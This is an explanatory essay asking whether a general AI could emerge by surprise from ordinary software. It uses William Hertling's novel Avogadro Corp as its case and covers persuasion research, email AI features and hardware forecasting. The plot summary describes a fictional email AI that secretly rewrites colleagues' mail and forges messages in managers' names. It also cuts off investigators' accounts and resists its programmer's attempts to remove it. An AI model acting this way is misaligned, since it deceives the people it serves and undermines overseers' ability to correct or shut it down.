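# Could a general AI emerge by surprise from ordinary software?

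## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

In *Avogadro Corp*, a 2011 science fiction novel by the American programmer William Hertling, a feature for an email service accidentally becomes a general AI, meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. The characters find out only after the program has begun to protect itself. The novel is a fairly detailed version of an old idea, that machine intelligence might arise as a by-product of software written for an everyday purpose such as sending mail or connecting telephone calls. Science fiction writers have used the idea since at least the 1950s, and it began to appear in serious forecasts in the 1990s.

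### The plot

Avogadro is a thinly disguised Google, with a search engine, maps, a phone operating system and an email service called AvoMail. David Ryan leads its Email Language Optimization Project, or ELOPe. According to the programmer John Walker, who reviewed the book on his website Fourmilab in 2014, ELOPe suggests changes to a message's wording that make the writer more likely to get what they want. It uses statistical analysis of text, the approach behind Watson, the IBM program that became a champion at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Because all AvoMail traffic passes through the company's servers, ELOPe can also draw on a recipient's earlier exchanges with other people. In the pilot test, the reworded messages persuade even members of the ELOPe team, who know that the program has reworded them.

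In Hertling's synopsis, ELOPe needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, which David hides from the company's executives. The vice president of operations gives him two weeks to reduce the number, but he and his chief architect, Mike Williams, cannot do it. A few days before the deadline, David instead adds a hidden directive to maximise the project's success. From then on, ELOPe filters the company's internal mail and secretly rewrites any message that mentions ELOPe.

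At first this works as David hoped. The project gains 5,000 servers from other divisions, and specialists in high-performance computing arrive to improve the code. Wayland (2012), reviewing the book for the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, mentions stranger events that follow, such as new applications that connect other programs to ELOPe by email, and requests to arm an offshore data centre with remote-controlled weapons. Employees who look too closely lose access to their accounts. Mike ends up on a pointless trip to Wisconsin, out of contact just when David needs him. Gene Keyes, an auditor who distrusts computers and works from paper, keeps finding financial discrepancies. David tries to remove his code but can't. By then there are hints in the news of ELOPe's influence far outside the company, in peace agreements and steadier financial markets, and the characters have to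 ask whether they should shut it down at all.

David means the program to deceive his colleagues, and it does, but he does not mean to create a system that plans, defends itself and takes an interest in world affairs. The claim concerns the step from the deceptive program to that system. Wayland describes this step cautiously, calling the rogue code "the spark that appears to create an AI" once the program has processed enough email. Whether anyone could have built even the first version of ELOPe in 2011 is a separate, technical question.

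### How the book began

The plot began as Hertling's side of an argument with a friend over lunch. Hertling, who likes to extrapolate computing trends decades ahead, argued that faster computers would inevitably lead to human-level AI. The friend replied that people would have to program it, and that they are not clever enough to write a program as clever as themselves. He challenged Hertling to describe how an AI could be born. Hertling answered with what he calls a "plausible extrapolation from known programming techniques", which became the novel. He tells the story in the text of a crowdfunding campaign that he drafted before publication, never launched, and posted on his blog some three years later.

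This explains why the accident matters so much to the book. The friend's objection has force only if somebody must understand an intelligence in order to produce one, so a story in which nobody designs the intelligence avoids it. This is a fair way to avoid the objection, because evolution produced human minds without any understanding. Hertling's side of the argument also survives, in the fight over servers. Still, a scenario can show at most that something is possible, and a scenario in a novel may not show even that, since the author decides which programs work.

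The most concise statement of the claim is in an endorsement carried by the same draft. Nathan Rutman, a software architect who worked on Lustre, a file system for very large computers, wrote that the book shows "how an AI could emerge, piece by piece, from technology available today". This is a publicity quotation from a specialist in data storage, so it isn't reliable evidence. Walker was more careful in his praise on Fourmilab, where he called it masterful to make the idea "seem plausible".

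### Telephones, moon computers and free calls

Hertling added office politics to an old idea, that AI could arise by accident. The SF Encyclopedia traces a line of stories in which AI is an emergent phenomenon, meaning that it appears in a complex system although none of the parts has it. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), people connect every computer in the universe, and the combined machine has frightening powers that none of the computers had separately. Arthur C. Clarke used the world's telephones instead in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *Playboy* printed in January 1964 according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* entry (other references give 1961 or 1965). History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* includes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, in which the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial,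 transport and military systems.

In both stories, a system becomes conscious only because it is large and connected enough. That makes them poor arguments, since the telephone network and then the internet grew far beyond anything that existed when Clarke wrote, and neither became conscious.

Other writers gave the machine a job before it became self-aware. The computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) acquires more and more tasks and upgrades until it "wakes up" as a character called Mike. Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977) is closest to Hertling's book. In it, a utility for getting free phone calls grows into Domino, a self-aware overseer of the world's networks. Like ELOPe, Domino begins as a small program with a purpose, and somebody has a selfish reason to keep extending it. The theme also appears after Hertling's book, in Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please",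 which won a Hugo Award in 2016. Its AI emerges from the systems behind a search engine.

Wayland groups Hertling with Brown and Clarke. He reads the premise of *Avogadro Corp* and its sequel as "Throw together enough computers in a network, and something will click". That seems wrong about the first book. ELOPe needs its servers, but it already had plenty of them when it was a harmless writing aid. It changes because one night a programmer typed in a goal. It also starts out as a limited AI program, unlike a telephone exchange. So Hertling asks the reader to believe a smaller claim than Clarke did: that software which already handles language well could, with a goal and more machines, come to handle nearly everything.

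### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, turned the idea into a prediction in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he first presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might together "wake up". People might become so closely joined to their computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

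Vinge wrote of the moment of arrival that "The precipitating event will likely be unexpected -- perhaps even by the researchers involved". He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team was "just tweaking some parameters". He added that if computers had spread into everyday objects by then, it might look as though human artefacts as a whole had suddenly awakened.

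Vinge argued that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such trials at far higher speed would outpace us by a comparable margin, and it could work on making a still more intelligent machine. Here he followed the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had called the result an "intelligence explosion". This argument concerns what happens once superhuman intelligence exists. It gives much less reason to think that the first such system will take its makers by surprise, and Vinge offered little support for that beyond the imagined researcher.

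He expected some warning signs, such as automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs, true technological unemployment, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He also described how general AI might never emerge. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Progress in chips could then level off before machines caught up.

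Vinge comes closest to Hertling's premise when he discusses "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to make people more capable. He thought this was probably an easier road than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He included mundane work such as office software for teams, decision support systems and the internet itself, and remarked that the developers mostly do not recognise it as intelligence amplification. This is also a claim about ordinary software whose makers don't realise what they are building, but the resulting intelligence is partly human. ELOPe, the program in Hertling's novel, falls somewhere between pure AI and intelligence amplification, because for much of the story it gets its way by sending emails that cause employees to do things.

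### What the words mean

Talk of machines "waking up" mixes consciousness with ability, and the two need not go together. The SF Encyclopedia notes that most science fiction writers would call a machine an AI only if it is self-aware. The definition of general AI given above concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without being conscious. Walker makes this point about ELOPe on Fourmilab, answering the question of whether it has become conscious with "Who knows?" Almost everybody would deny that Watson was conscious, yet it was a formidable *Jeopardy!* contestant.

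The opposite of general AI is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Watson, as it appeared on the quiz show, answered quiz questions. ELOPe is narrow when it rewords emails, but by the end of the book it manages money, people, construction and diplomacy, which makes it general or close to it. The border is blurred because "most intellectual tasks" leaves open which tasks count and how well a system must do them. People can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether general AI has arrived.

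Hertling wrote before large language models, which now dominate the subject. These systems, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that developers train to predict text and that people can then use for many tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and it is what David and the vice president of operations quarrel about. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

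An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, search or code. In the story, ELOPe becomes an agent when David gives it a goal and lets it change other people's mail without asking them. Before that, it only proposes sentences, and a person decides whether to send them.

### Four claims in one story

A reader persuaded by *Avogadro Corp* has accepted four claims: that the parts of a general AI already exist (availability), that nobody needs to be trying to build one (lack of intent), that its abilities can increase abruptly (suddenness), and that people may neither expect it nor notice it (surprise). Any one of these could be true while the other three are false, although the plot connects them so closely that they feel like a single idea.

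Even if every component of a general AI were already available, its arrival need not be a surprise. A company could announce that it will put them together, spend fifteen years on the job, publish its results each spring and finish about when it said it would. Rutman's phrase about technology available today would be exactly right, but nothing else in the novel would resemble what happened.

Lack of intent means only that nobody intends to build a general AI. The people involved still intend something, as David intends to save his project. Lack of intent also doesn't depend on old parts or on speed. For example, a laboratory might invent an entirely new kind of program to forecast the weather, then find over the next ten years that it can also learn law and medicine, with everyone watching and more or less predicting it. Vinge's startled researchers don't illustrate lack of intent, because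 they are working on AI models and presumably hope to succeed. They just didn't expect this version to be the one that succeeded.

Suddenness describes how ability changes over time, not whether anyone intended the change. A bridge carries no traffic until its last span is in place, and then it carries full traffic, on a date the engineers set years before. Similarly, a new AI design could do nothing useful until its final component is added, and then do what its designers said it would.

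Surprise differs from the other claims because it concerns the observers, not the machine. Even slow, deliberate progress will surprise anyone who isn't following it. The other claims do make surprise more likely, because people rarely look for a result that nobody is aiming at, and a jump leaves less time to notice. But the claim of surprise still needs direct evidence that people were, or will be, surprised.

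It also matters whether the people surprised are the builders, who work on the system, the experts, who know the field but not necessarily that system, or the public. A secret project could astonish the public and most experts without surprising its own staff. Work done in the open can surprise experts too. *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025) is an oral history of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The field helped to invent large language models, which then upended it. "Something very significant has happened to the field," the linguist Christopher Potts says in it. Later recollections are an imperfect guide to what people expected at the time. But even if the experts were surprised, the developers were building language models on purpose, so the models did not emerge by accident.

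The builders in the novel neither predict the AI nor notice it promptly. David expects his directive only to win him servers. Mike starts to suspect only when he is stranded in Wisconsin. Keyes, who knows nothing of AI, provides the evidence for senior management from paper accounts that the program cannot alter. Failing to notice differs from failing to predict, because people can expect general AI for decades and still miss its arrival or be startled by it. Vinge thought the idea of the singularity would loom larger until it became commonplace, but that the event itself "may still be a great surprise".

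## Could the email program in Avogadro Corp have been built?

Availability is the easiest of the four claims to check against the novel, because its author, Hertling, has done much of the checking himself. On his website, he labels the technologies in *Avogadro Corp* and its sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, as "Real", "Research" or "Made Up".

### Hertling's audit

Six of Hertling's eight items are "Real". The Swedish data centre in a former nuclear bunker is Pionen, which belongs to the company Bahnhof and lies nearly a hundred feet underground. The wave-power machines resemble those of Pelamis Wave Power, which installed some off Portugal in 2008. The deck robots on the offshore barges resemble the Talon, an armed, tank-like machine from Foster-Miller. Bridges between email and the web also exist, and they let a program use websites by sending and receiving only email. IBM had a technical paper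 about one when Hertling was writing, and a service called www4mail appears to have worked since 1998. The floating data centres count as "Research", because Google filed a patent application for them in 2007.

The only item labeled "Made Up" is "language optimization based on recommendation engines", which is ELOPe. Hertling thinks it is possible but "not a straightforward extrapolation", which is more cautious than what he wrote in his crowdfunding draft. Counting the labels gives the wrong impression, because the story needs the program but could do without the bunker, the barges or the robots.

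### From film ratings to email

A recommendation engine uses the tastes of many other people to predict how much someone will like something they haven't tried. Netflix adopted the technique when it rented out DVDs. A guest explains in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that everybody wanted the blockbusters, so the company needed something else to offer when it ran out of them. In 2006 it announced the Netflix Prize, a million dollars for the first team to beat its own engine, Cinematch, by 10%. Hundreds of teams did better than Cinematch, but none reached 10% until 2009. Hertling also entered, and within a few weeks he saw other uses for the technique. He says one of them made customer support articles 25% more helpful.

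Such an engine works from a table with a row for every customer and a column for every film. Customers have filled in a few of the cells with ratings from one to five stars, and the engine predicts the rest. A common method, matrix factorization, gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the customer's first number by the film's first number, does the same with the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. For example, the first number might happen to track action and the second romance. A customer with 0.9 and 0.1 would then be predicted to give a film with 5 and 1 a rating of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 stars, and a film with 1 and 5 only 1.4. Nobody programs these categories in, though. The computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible.

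This method is harder to apply to email than to films. The obvious way is to treat recipients as customers and wordings of a request as films, with a rating that records whether the recipient agreed. But thousands of people rate the same film, while most sentences are new. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which describes a Google email feature, reports that in a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once. Netflix customers also rated films themselves, but email recipients don't rate whether a message got its sender what he wanted. Finally, a recommendation engine only chooses items from a catalogue, while ELOPe has to write the text itself.

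### Perkins's three parts

Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of the company Weotta, wrote the best analysis of what ELOPe would need, in a blog post that Hertling quotes at length. Perkins divides the job into topic analysis, outcome analysis and language generation. Topic analysis means working out what an email is about, such as a budget request or a change of schedule. Language generation means producing the new wording. Perkins thought both were feasible, and software libraries were already available to help with them. He may have been too optimistic about generation, since five years after the novel came out, Google's engineers did not trust a neural network to freely compose even a one-line reply.

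Outcome analysis means finding out which emails got the best responses and what language those emails have in common. Perkins compared it to a "next-generation" form of sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative. The only way he could think of to do it with decent accuracy was to have people check an enormous number of examples by hand, which he called technically possible but very expensive.

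For example, a manager might ask for 200 servers by Friday and get the reply "Let me look into it." To label this exchange a success or a failure, somebody has to know what the manager wanted and whether the servers came, perhaps three weeks later and after a phone call that the emails don't record. Even a correct label doesn't prove that the wording mattered. The request may have succeeded because the manager is senior, in which case a program that looks for language common to successful emails will learn to imitate the tone of senior people. Varying the wording at random and comparing the results would avoid this problem, but that is hard to do with a request somebody makes only once.

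Perkins also saw that people differ in what persuades them, so one model of successful language would not work for everybody. ELOPe would need a separate model for each cluster of people who respond alike, and the clusters would change with the topic. A colleague who wants figures in a budget request may want flattery in an invitation. For example, 1,000 topics with an average of 50 clusters each would require 50,000 models.

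Perkins pointed out that this would explain why ELOPe uses so many servers. But it would also leave each model with very little training data, which more servers would not fix. Kannan and colleagues trained their Google feature on 238 million messages, of which 153 million had received no reply. If the remaining 85 million were divided evenly among 50,000 models, each would have 1,700 examples.

### Software that learned which words work

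Within a few years, companies were selling outcome analysis for marketing emails. *You can't say no to Citi's robo-clickbait* (Hackett, 2015) describes Persado, a three-year-old start-up whose software wrote marketing messages for the bank Citi. Persado had sorted emotional appeals into 19 categories and collected phrases to use, including 250 ways to say "Call now". The software generated possible wordings, tested some of them on customers and sent out the most successful. Persado said that Citi's customers opened 70% more of the emails and that clicks on the links inside rose by 114%. Citi confirmed only that it used the technology. *This Software Could Persuade More People to Open Your Marketing Emails* (Clancy, 2016) reports that Persado had about 70 large clients by then and used results from millions of messages to identify which language was most likely to work on particular demographic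 groups. At the casino company Caesars, the software's subject lines raised the share of emails opened by as much as 24% in some tests.

These figures come from a seller and a satisfied customer, so they are probably somewhat high. Still, the product did much of what Hertling had imagined. This was possible because marketing avoids both difficulties in the 200-server example. A company sends the same offer to many thousands of people, can give different wordings to different groups, and sees at once who clicks.

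Later systems came closer to ELOPe by rewriting text that a person had already written. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, describes a 2020 system that Mishra and colleagues trained on pairs of similar adverts whose click rates differed by more than 10%. The system rewrote existing adverts to try to get more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that Meta, Facebook's owner, trained for a similar purpose by giving it higher scores for adverts that performed better. In a test with 34,849 advertisers, the model significantly raised click rates. Neither system had to infer what the sender wanted, since every advertiser wants clicks.

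### Smart Reply and Smart Compose

Google, the model for Avogadro, did build language software into its email service. Smart Reply offered three short answers to an incoming message, which the user could send with one tap. Kannan and colleagues describe how it worked. A small neural network first estimated whether the message was likely to get a short reply, and let through about 11% of mail. A larger network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), then processed the message one word at a time and calculated how probable each possible reply was. A filter removed answers that meant the same thing, so that the user would not see three versions of "I'll be there". The larger network tended strongly to rank positive replies highest, so if the top answers included a yes but no refusal, the software added a refusal.

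The network could have written its own replies, but the most probable answer in real mail is sometimes "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone", so the engineers restricted it to a list of replies. To make the list, they took sentences that many users had written, grouped them by meaning using a few hand-labelled examples, and had people check the groups. By 2016, Smart Reply was helping to write 10% of the replies people sent from phones in Inbox, one of Google's email apps.

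Smart Reply estimated P(reply | message), the probability that a person who had received a given message would send a given reply. ELOPe would have had to estimate P(success | wording, recipient), the probability that a given wording would get a given recipient to do what the sender wanted. Google had access to an enormous store of mail, as Avogadro does, and used it to save people typing. Kannan and colleagues trained their network to give high probability to the replies that people had sent, and the data didn't record whether those replies had worked.

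*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee et al., 2019) describes a more ambitious feature, which suggested how to finish a sentence as the user typed it. The team trained it on about 8 billion English messages. To predict the next words, the network used the sentence so far, the subject line, the previous email, the date and the user's region, so that it could offer "Happy Thanksgiving" in the right month. Nine in ten suggestions had to appear within 60 milliseconds. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, predicted text better than an LSTM but took too long, so the team chose an LSTM.

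Smart Compose also adapted to individuals, though in a much cheaper way than Perkins had imagined. Alongside one large model for everybody, Google trained a tiny model for each user on the emails that the user had sent in recent months. The tiny model was little more than a record of which words tended to follow which. The software mixed the two predictions:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

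In offline tests, the mixture of the global and personal models worked best when α, the weight of the personal model, was 0.4. When one tester typed "Will this work for sm", the global model suggested "small group", but the mixture suggested "smartcompose". Users accepted about 6% more suggestions after Google added the personal models.

Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so this design could involve far more than 50,000 models. That number was manageable because the shared model already contained nearly everything that people's English has in common, so each personal model could be tiny. The harder problem is that ELOPe has to learn what the recipient responds to, whereas these personal models learned how the sender writes, which any sent-mail folder shows.

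### One model for every topic

Chen and colleagues' plans for future work included pre-training, which means training a network on a large amount of general text before adapting it to a particular job. AI companies took this idea much further and produced large language models. A single large language model can write about budgets, holidays and car insurance because it has learned all of them with the same parameters. It can also write for different readers if the user describes them in the prompt, the instructions given to the model. A few lines in a prompt can therefore replace Perkins's N topics and M clusters.

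In 2023 Google added a "Help me write" feature to Gmail, which uses a large language model to draft a whole email from a short instruction. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Fu and colleagues compared suggestions of whole emails with suggestions of single sentences. People who received whole emails became editors and finished faster, while those who received single sentences felt more in control and wrote more original text.

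In the novel, an email feature comes first and general ability grows out of it. The real order was close to the reverse, because companies set out to build general models and then powerful email features came from those models. This counts against the claim that general AI could arise without anyone intending it, at least along this route. By the time anyone could have built ELOPe as Hertling describes it, they would most likely have built it from a system that was already fairly general, so the general ability would not have emerged from the email program.

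But the reversal is not complete. Smart Compose was a language model, and Google trained it to predict the next word, just as developers train large language models. There were also personal links. Kannan and colleagues thank Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for his advice, and Andrew Dai, who worked on Smart Compose, co-wrote one of the two papers on pre-training that had inspired the team. Hertling was right to suspect that software for predicting people's emails was related to something much bigger, but Google's email models did not turn into it and went on finishing sentences until better models came along.

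### How well does AI persuade?

The novel also assumes that a program can find wording that gets people to do things. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of this. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

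One part of the study closely resembles Perkins's outcome analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with known results to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's output. It predicted how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. Perkins was right that the work would need a lot of data from people, but a single reward model covered all the issues and participants. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, so here too the general model came first.

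Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much each of several changes added to the shift in opinion:

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Using information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much compute in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
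| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

Personalization, the feature that makes ELOPe seem uncanny, had the smallest effect. The personalized models received each participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age, party and education. Personalization added less than one point in every version. In open models, whose parameters anyone can download, training for persuasion had over five times the effect of personalization. In commercial models such as GPT-4.5, both had similarly small effects. However, two releases of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart even though they differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage, so training can matter a great deal in commercial models too.

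This counts against the N × M design, because it suggests that what persuades one person mostly persuades another. It may not fully apply to ELOPe, which has years of each recipient's private mail to work with. Smaller studies disagree with one another, according to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). In one, GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a program that misjudged its readers could be less persuasive than one that sent everyone the same message.

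Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and most persuasive when told simply to supply facts and evidence. That instruction also made them less accurate; the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right with it, compared with 78% under other instructions. In these experiments the amount of argument mattered more than the phrasing, whereas Perkins had pictured a search for the language that successful emails have in common.

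### AI against expert persuaders

ELOPe also has to be more persuasive than the people whose emails it rewrites. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. Persuaders from the general public shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after hours of paid preparation and with cash prizes on offer, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual human did better than the AI average.

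The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to zero.

That result matters for the novel because ELOPe rewords ordinary emails and cannot fill them with facts without somebody noticing. At that length, AI seems to write about as persuasively as a champion debater, which would still be roughly twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. The comparison with conversation in the 2025 experiments implies that one 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 7 points in 100. Shifts of that size are useful to a sales department or a political campaign because they add up over many thousands of people.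 But ELOPe needs a handful of executives to reverse their decisions, and such a small average shift would rarely achieve that.

ELOPe needs people to act, not just to change their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and those on behaviour, so a program that was good at changing minds might not be good at getting servers. The comparison with experts also included professional fundraisers, and participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. Giving up 5,000 servers is a much bigger step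 than signing a petition or donating a few pence, though, because a manager would have to explain it to somebody.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This would matter little in the novel, where people only need to stay persuaded until the servers have moved. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a text as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, which lends some support to the detail that ELOPe's own developers fall for its messages. The program might also change the views of the people writing with it, an effect Hertling may not have thought of. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested a writing assistant much like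 Smart Compose and found that its suggestions influenced its users' opinions.

### Forged emails

Much of what ELOPe achieves in the second half of the book does not depend on clever wording. Hertling gives an example in his audit, under "decision-making via email", which he marks "Real". A manager is about to go on holiday. ELOPe writes to an employee in the manager's name, explains a decision and asks the employee to handle any questions about it. ELOPe also announces the decision to everybody else, naming this employee as the contact. The manager is away and a real colleague vouches for the plan, so nobody has a reason to doubt it.

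This is a familiar kind of fraud, and it requires much less than outcome analysis. The program must write a believable email, know who is away, and be able to send mail from other people's accounts. Hertling drew on his own experience from 2003 to 2011, when his colleagues all worked in other places and often learned of decisions by email. Some Google employees who read the book told him that the deception would work less well at their company, where people sat in the same place and settled far more in person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they note that people may be more persuasive when their audience already knows and trusts them. A program that writes in a trusted colleague's name benefits from that trust, so the email access that David gives ELOPe in one night's work may help it more than its skill with language.

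## Was computing power the only thing missing?

Nobody could have built ELOPe in 2011 as Hertling describes it, and the general models that might have done its job appeared roughly a decade later. Hertling would attribute the delay to hardware. Hertling's *How to Predict the Future* (2013) argues that the best way to predict when an invention will arrive is to ignore progress in software, estimate how much computing power or bandwidth the invention needs, and extend the hardware trend until it reaches that level.

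### Hertling's spreadsheet

He began in the mid-1990s as a graduate student in computer science, when researchers kept promising that streaming video would arrive the following year. He calculated the data rate that barely acceptable video would need, rather than following their work on compression. At 320 by 200 pixels, one byte per pixel and 16 frames a second, video takes about 8 million bits a second. He assumed that compression could cut this to a fifth, or 1.6 million. The trend in the speed of his own modems implied that home connections would be that fast by 2005, and YouTube arrived in February of that year. He used the same spreadsheet to predict a music downloading service in 1999 or 2000, and Napster appeared in June 1999.

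For processing power, Hertling compares two personal computer chips. An Intel Pentium Pro from 1996 ran 541 million instructions per second (MIPS), and an Intel Core i7 from 2011 ran 177,730. The yearly growth is the fifteenth root of the ratio:

(177,730 ÷ 541)^(1/15) = 328.5^(1/15) ≈ 1.47

If personal computers became 1.47 times faster each year, one in 2025 would run at about 40 million MIPS, some 220 times the 2011 speed. Hertling used such projections to estimate that human-level AI would arrive between 2024 and 2050. The range is wide because he considered different estimates of how much computing power human intelligence requires, and different numbers of computers working together. The 2024 date is for a cluster of more than 1,000 computers.

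Hertling thought that an invention becomes possible when the hardware is good enough and inevitable when the hardware is common. At the South by Southwest festival, another speaker on his panel objected that AI contains very difficult problems, each of which needs talented researchers. Hertling agreed, but he thought the world had plenty of talented people, and that they would make fast progress once they could afford the equipment. He had seen this happen with autopilots for small drones, which laboratories used to build for $20,000 and part-time hobbyists were making for $500 by the time he wrote.

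His test case was Watson, IBM's quiz champion, which ran on $3 million worth of hardware with 2,880 processing cores. He expected personal computers to match it in about 2025. He predicted that hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would then work on an open-source equivalent, after which AI would "really take off."

These enthusiasts would be trying to build an AI, so the argument gives no reason to expect a general AI that nobody intended. It does support availability, and to some extent surprise, since nobody can keep track of that many hobbyists.

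The comparison with streaming video also depends on computing power being the only thing missing. Engineers in 1994 knew what a video player had to do and roughly how to make one, so bandwidth was what held them back. In 2013 nobody knew what program would make a computer generally intelligent, so nobody could directly calculate what hardware it would need. Hertling acknowledges that the method fails for some inventions, and doubts that anyone could have used it to predict Wikipedia.

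### The brain as a yardstick

Forecasters who lack the program often use the human brain in its place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a report on the brain's computing power, which he summarises in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method is to count signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. Modelling the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

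Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Other estimates start with the computing done by the retina and scale it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ when scaled up this way, while newer neural network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

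This uncertainty makes a large difference to Hertling's dates. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.47 each year, it takes about six years to improve tenfold, and about 36 years to go from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹.

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, hardware was not the only thing missing. When he wrote, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations a second, so ten of them would have matched a brain. The Fugaku supercomputer was about 400 times as powerful as a brain. Neither ran anything close to a human-level AI, because nobody had the program. As the economist Robin Hanson put it, "AI takes software, not just hardware." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, had already warned in 2013 that enough hardware might not be sufficient. It pointed out that Vinge based his 1993 forecast on hardware trends, but added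 in a 2003 reprint that the software problem might remain unsolved even with sufficient hardware.

Carlsmith notes that training a neural network turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't know how to code directly. More hardware can therefore make up for some of the insight that programmers lack. This is a better reply than the one Hertling gave, and it is also the best answer to the friend whose objection led to the novel.

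But training a system takes far more computing than running it, so hardware fast enough to run a general AI may be far too slow to train one. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games. Training a language model can take much more computing than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated in 2026 that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A computer running at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 16,000 years to do that.

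### Hardware overhang

Suppose computers become powerful enough for general AI long before anyone finds the right program. In the meantime, chips keep getting cheaper, and companies keep buying them for other work. When somebody finds the program, there is already enough hardware to run it very fast or in many copies. AI researchers call this surplus a hardware overhang.

Chess shows how large such a surplus can be. According to a comparison cited by MIRI, IBM's Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Deep Junior played at that level in 2003 with a hundredth as many. If somebody had thought of Deep Junior's methods in 1997, Deep Blue's computer could have run a hundred world-class chess programs at once.

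In Hertling's novel, the surplus computing power is in Avogadro's data centres. ELOPe can gain 5,000 servers quickly because the company already owns them and uses them for other things. Such a surplus, or overhang, therefore makes a sudden arrival more plausible, and the later the discovery comes, the bigger the jump could be.

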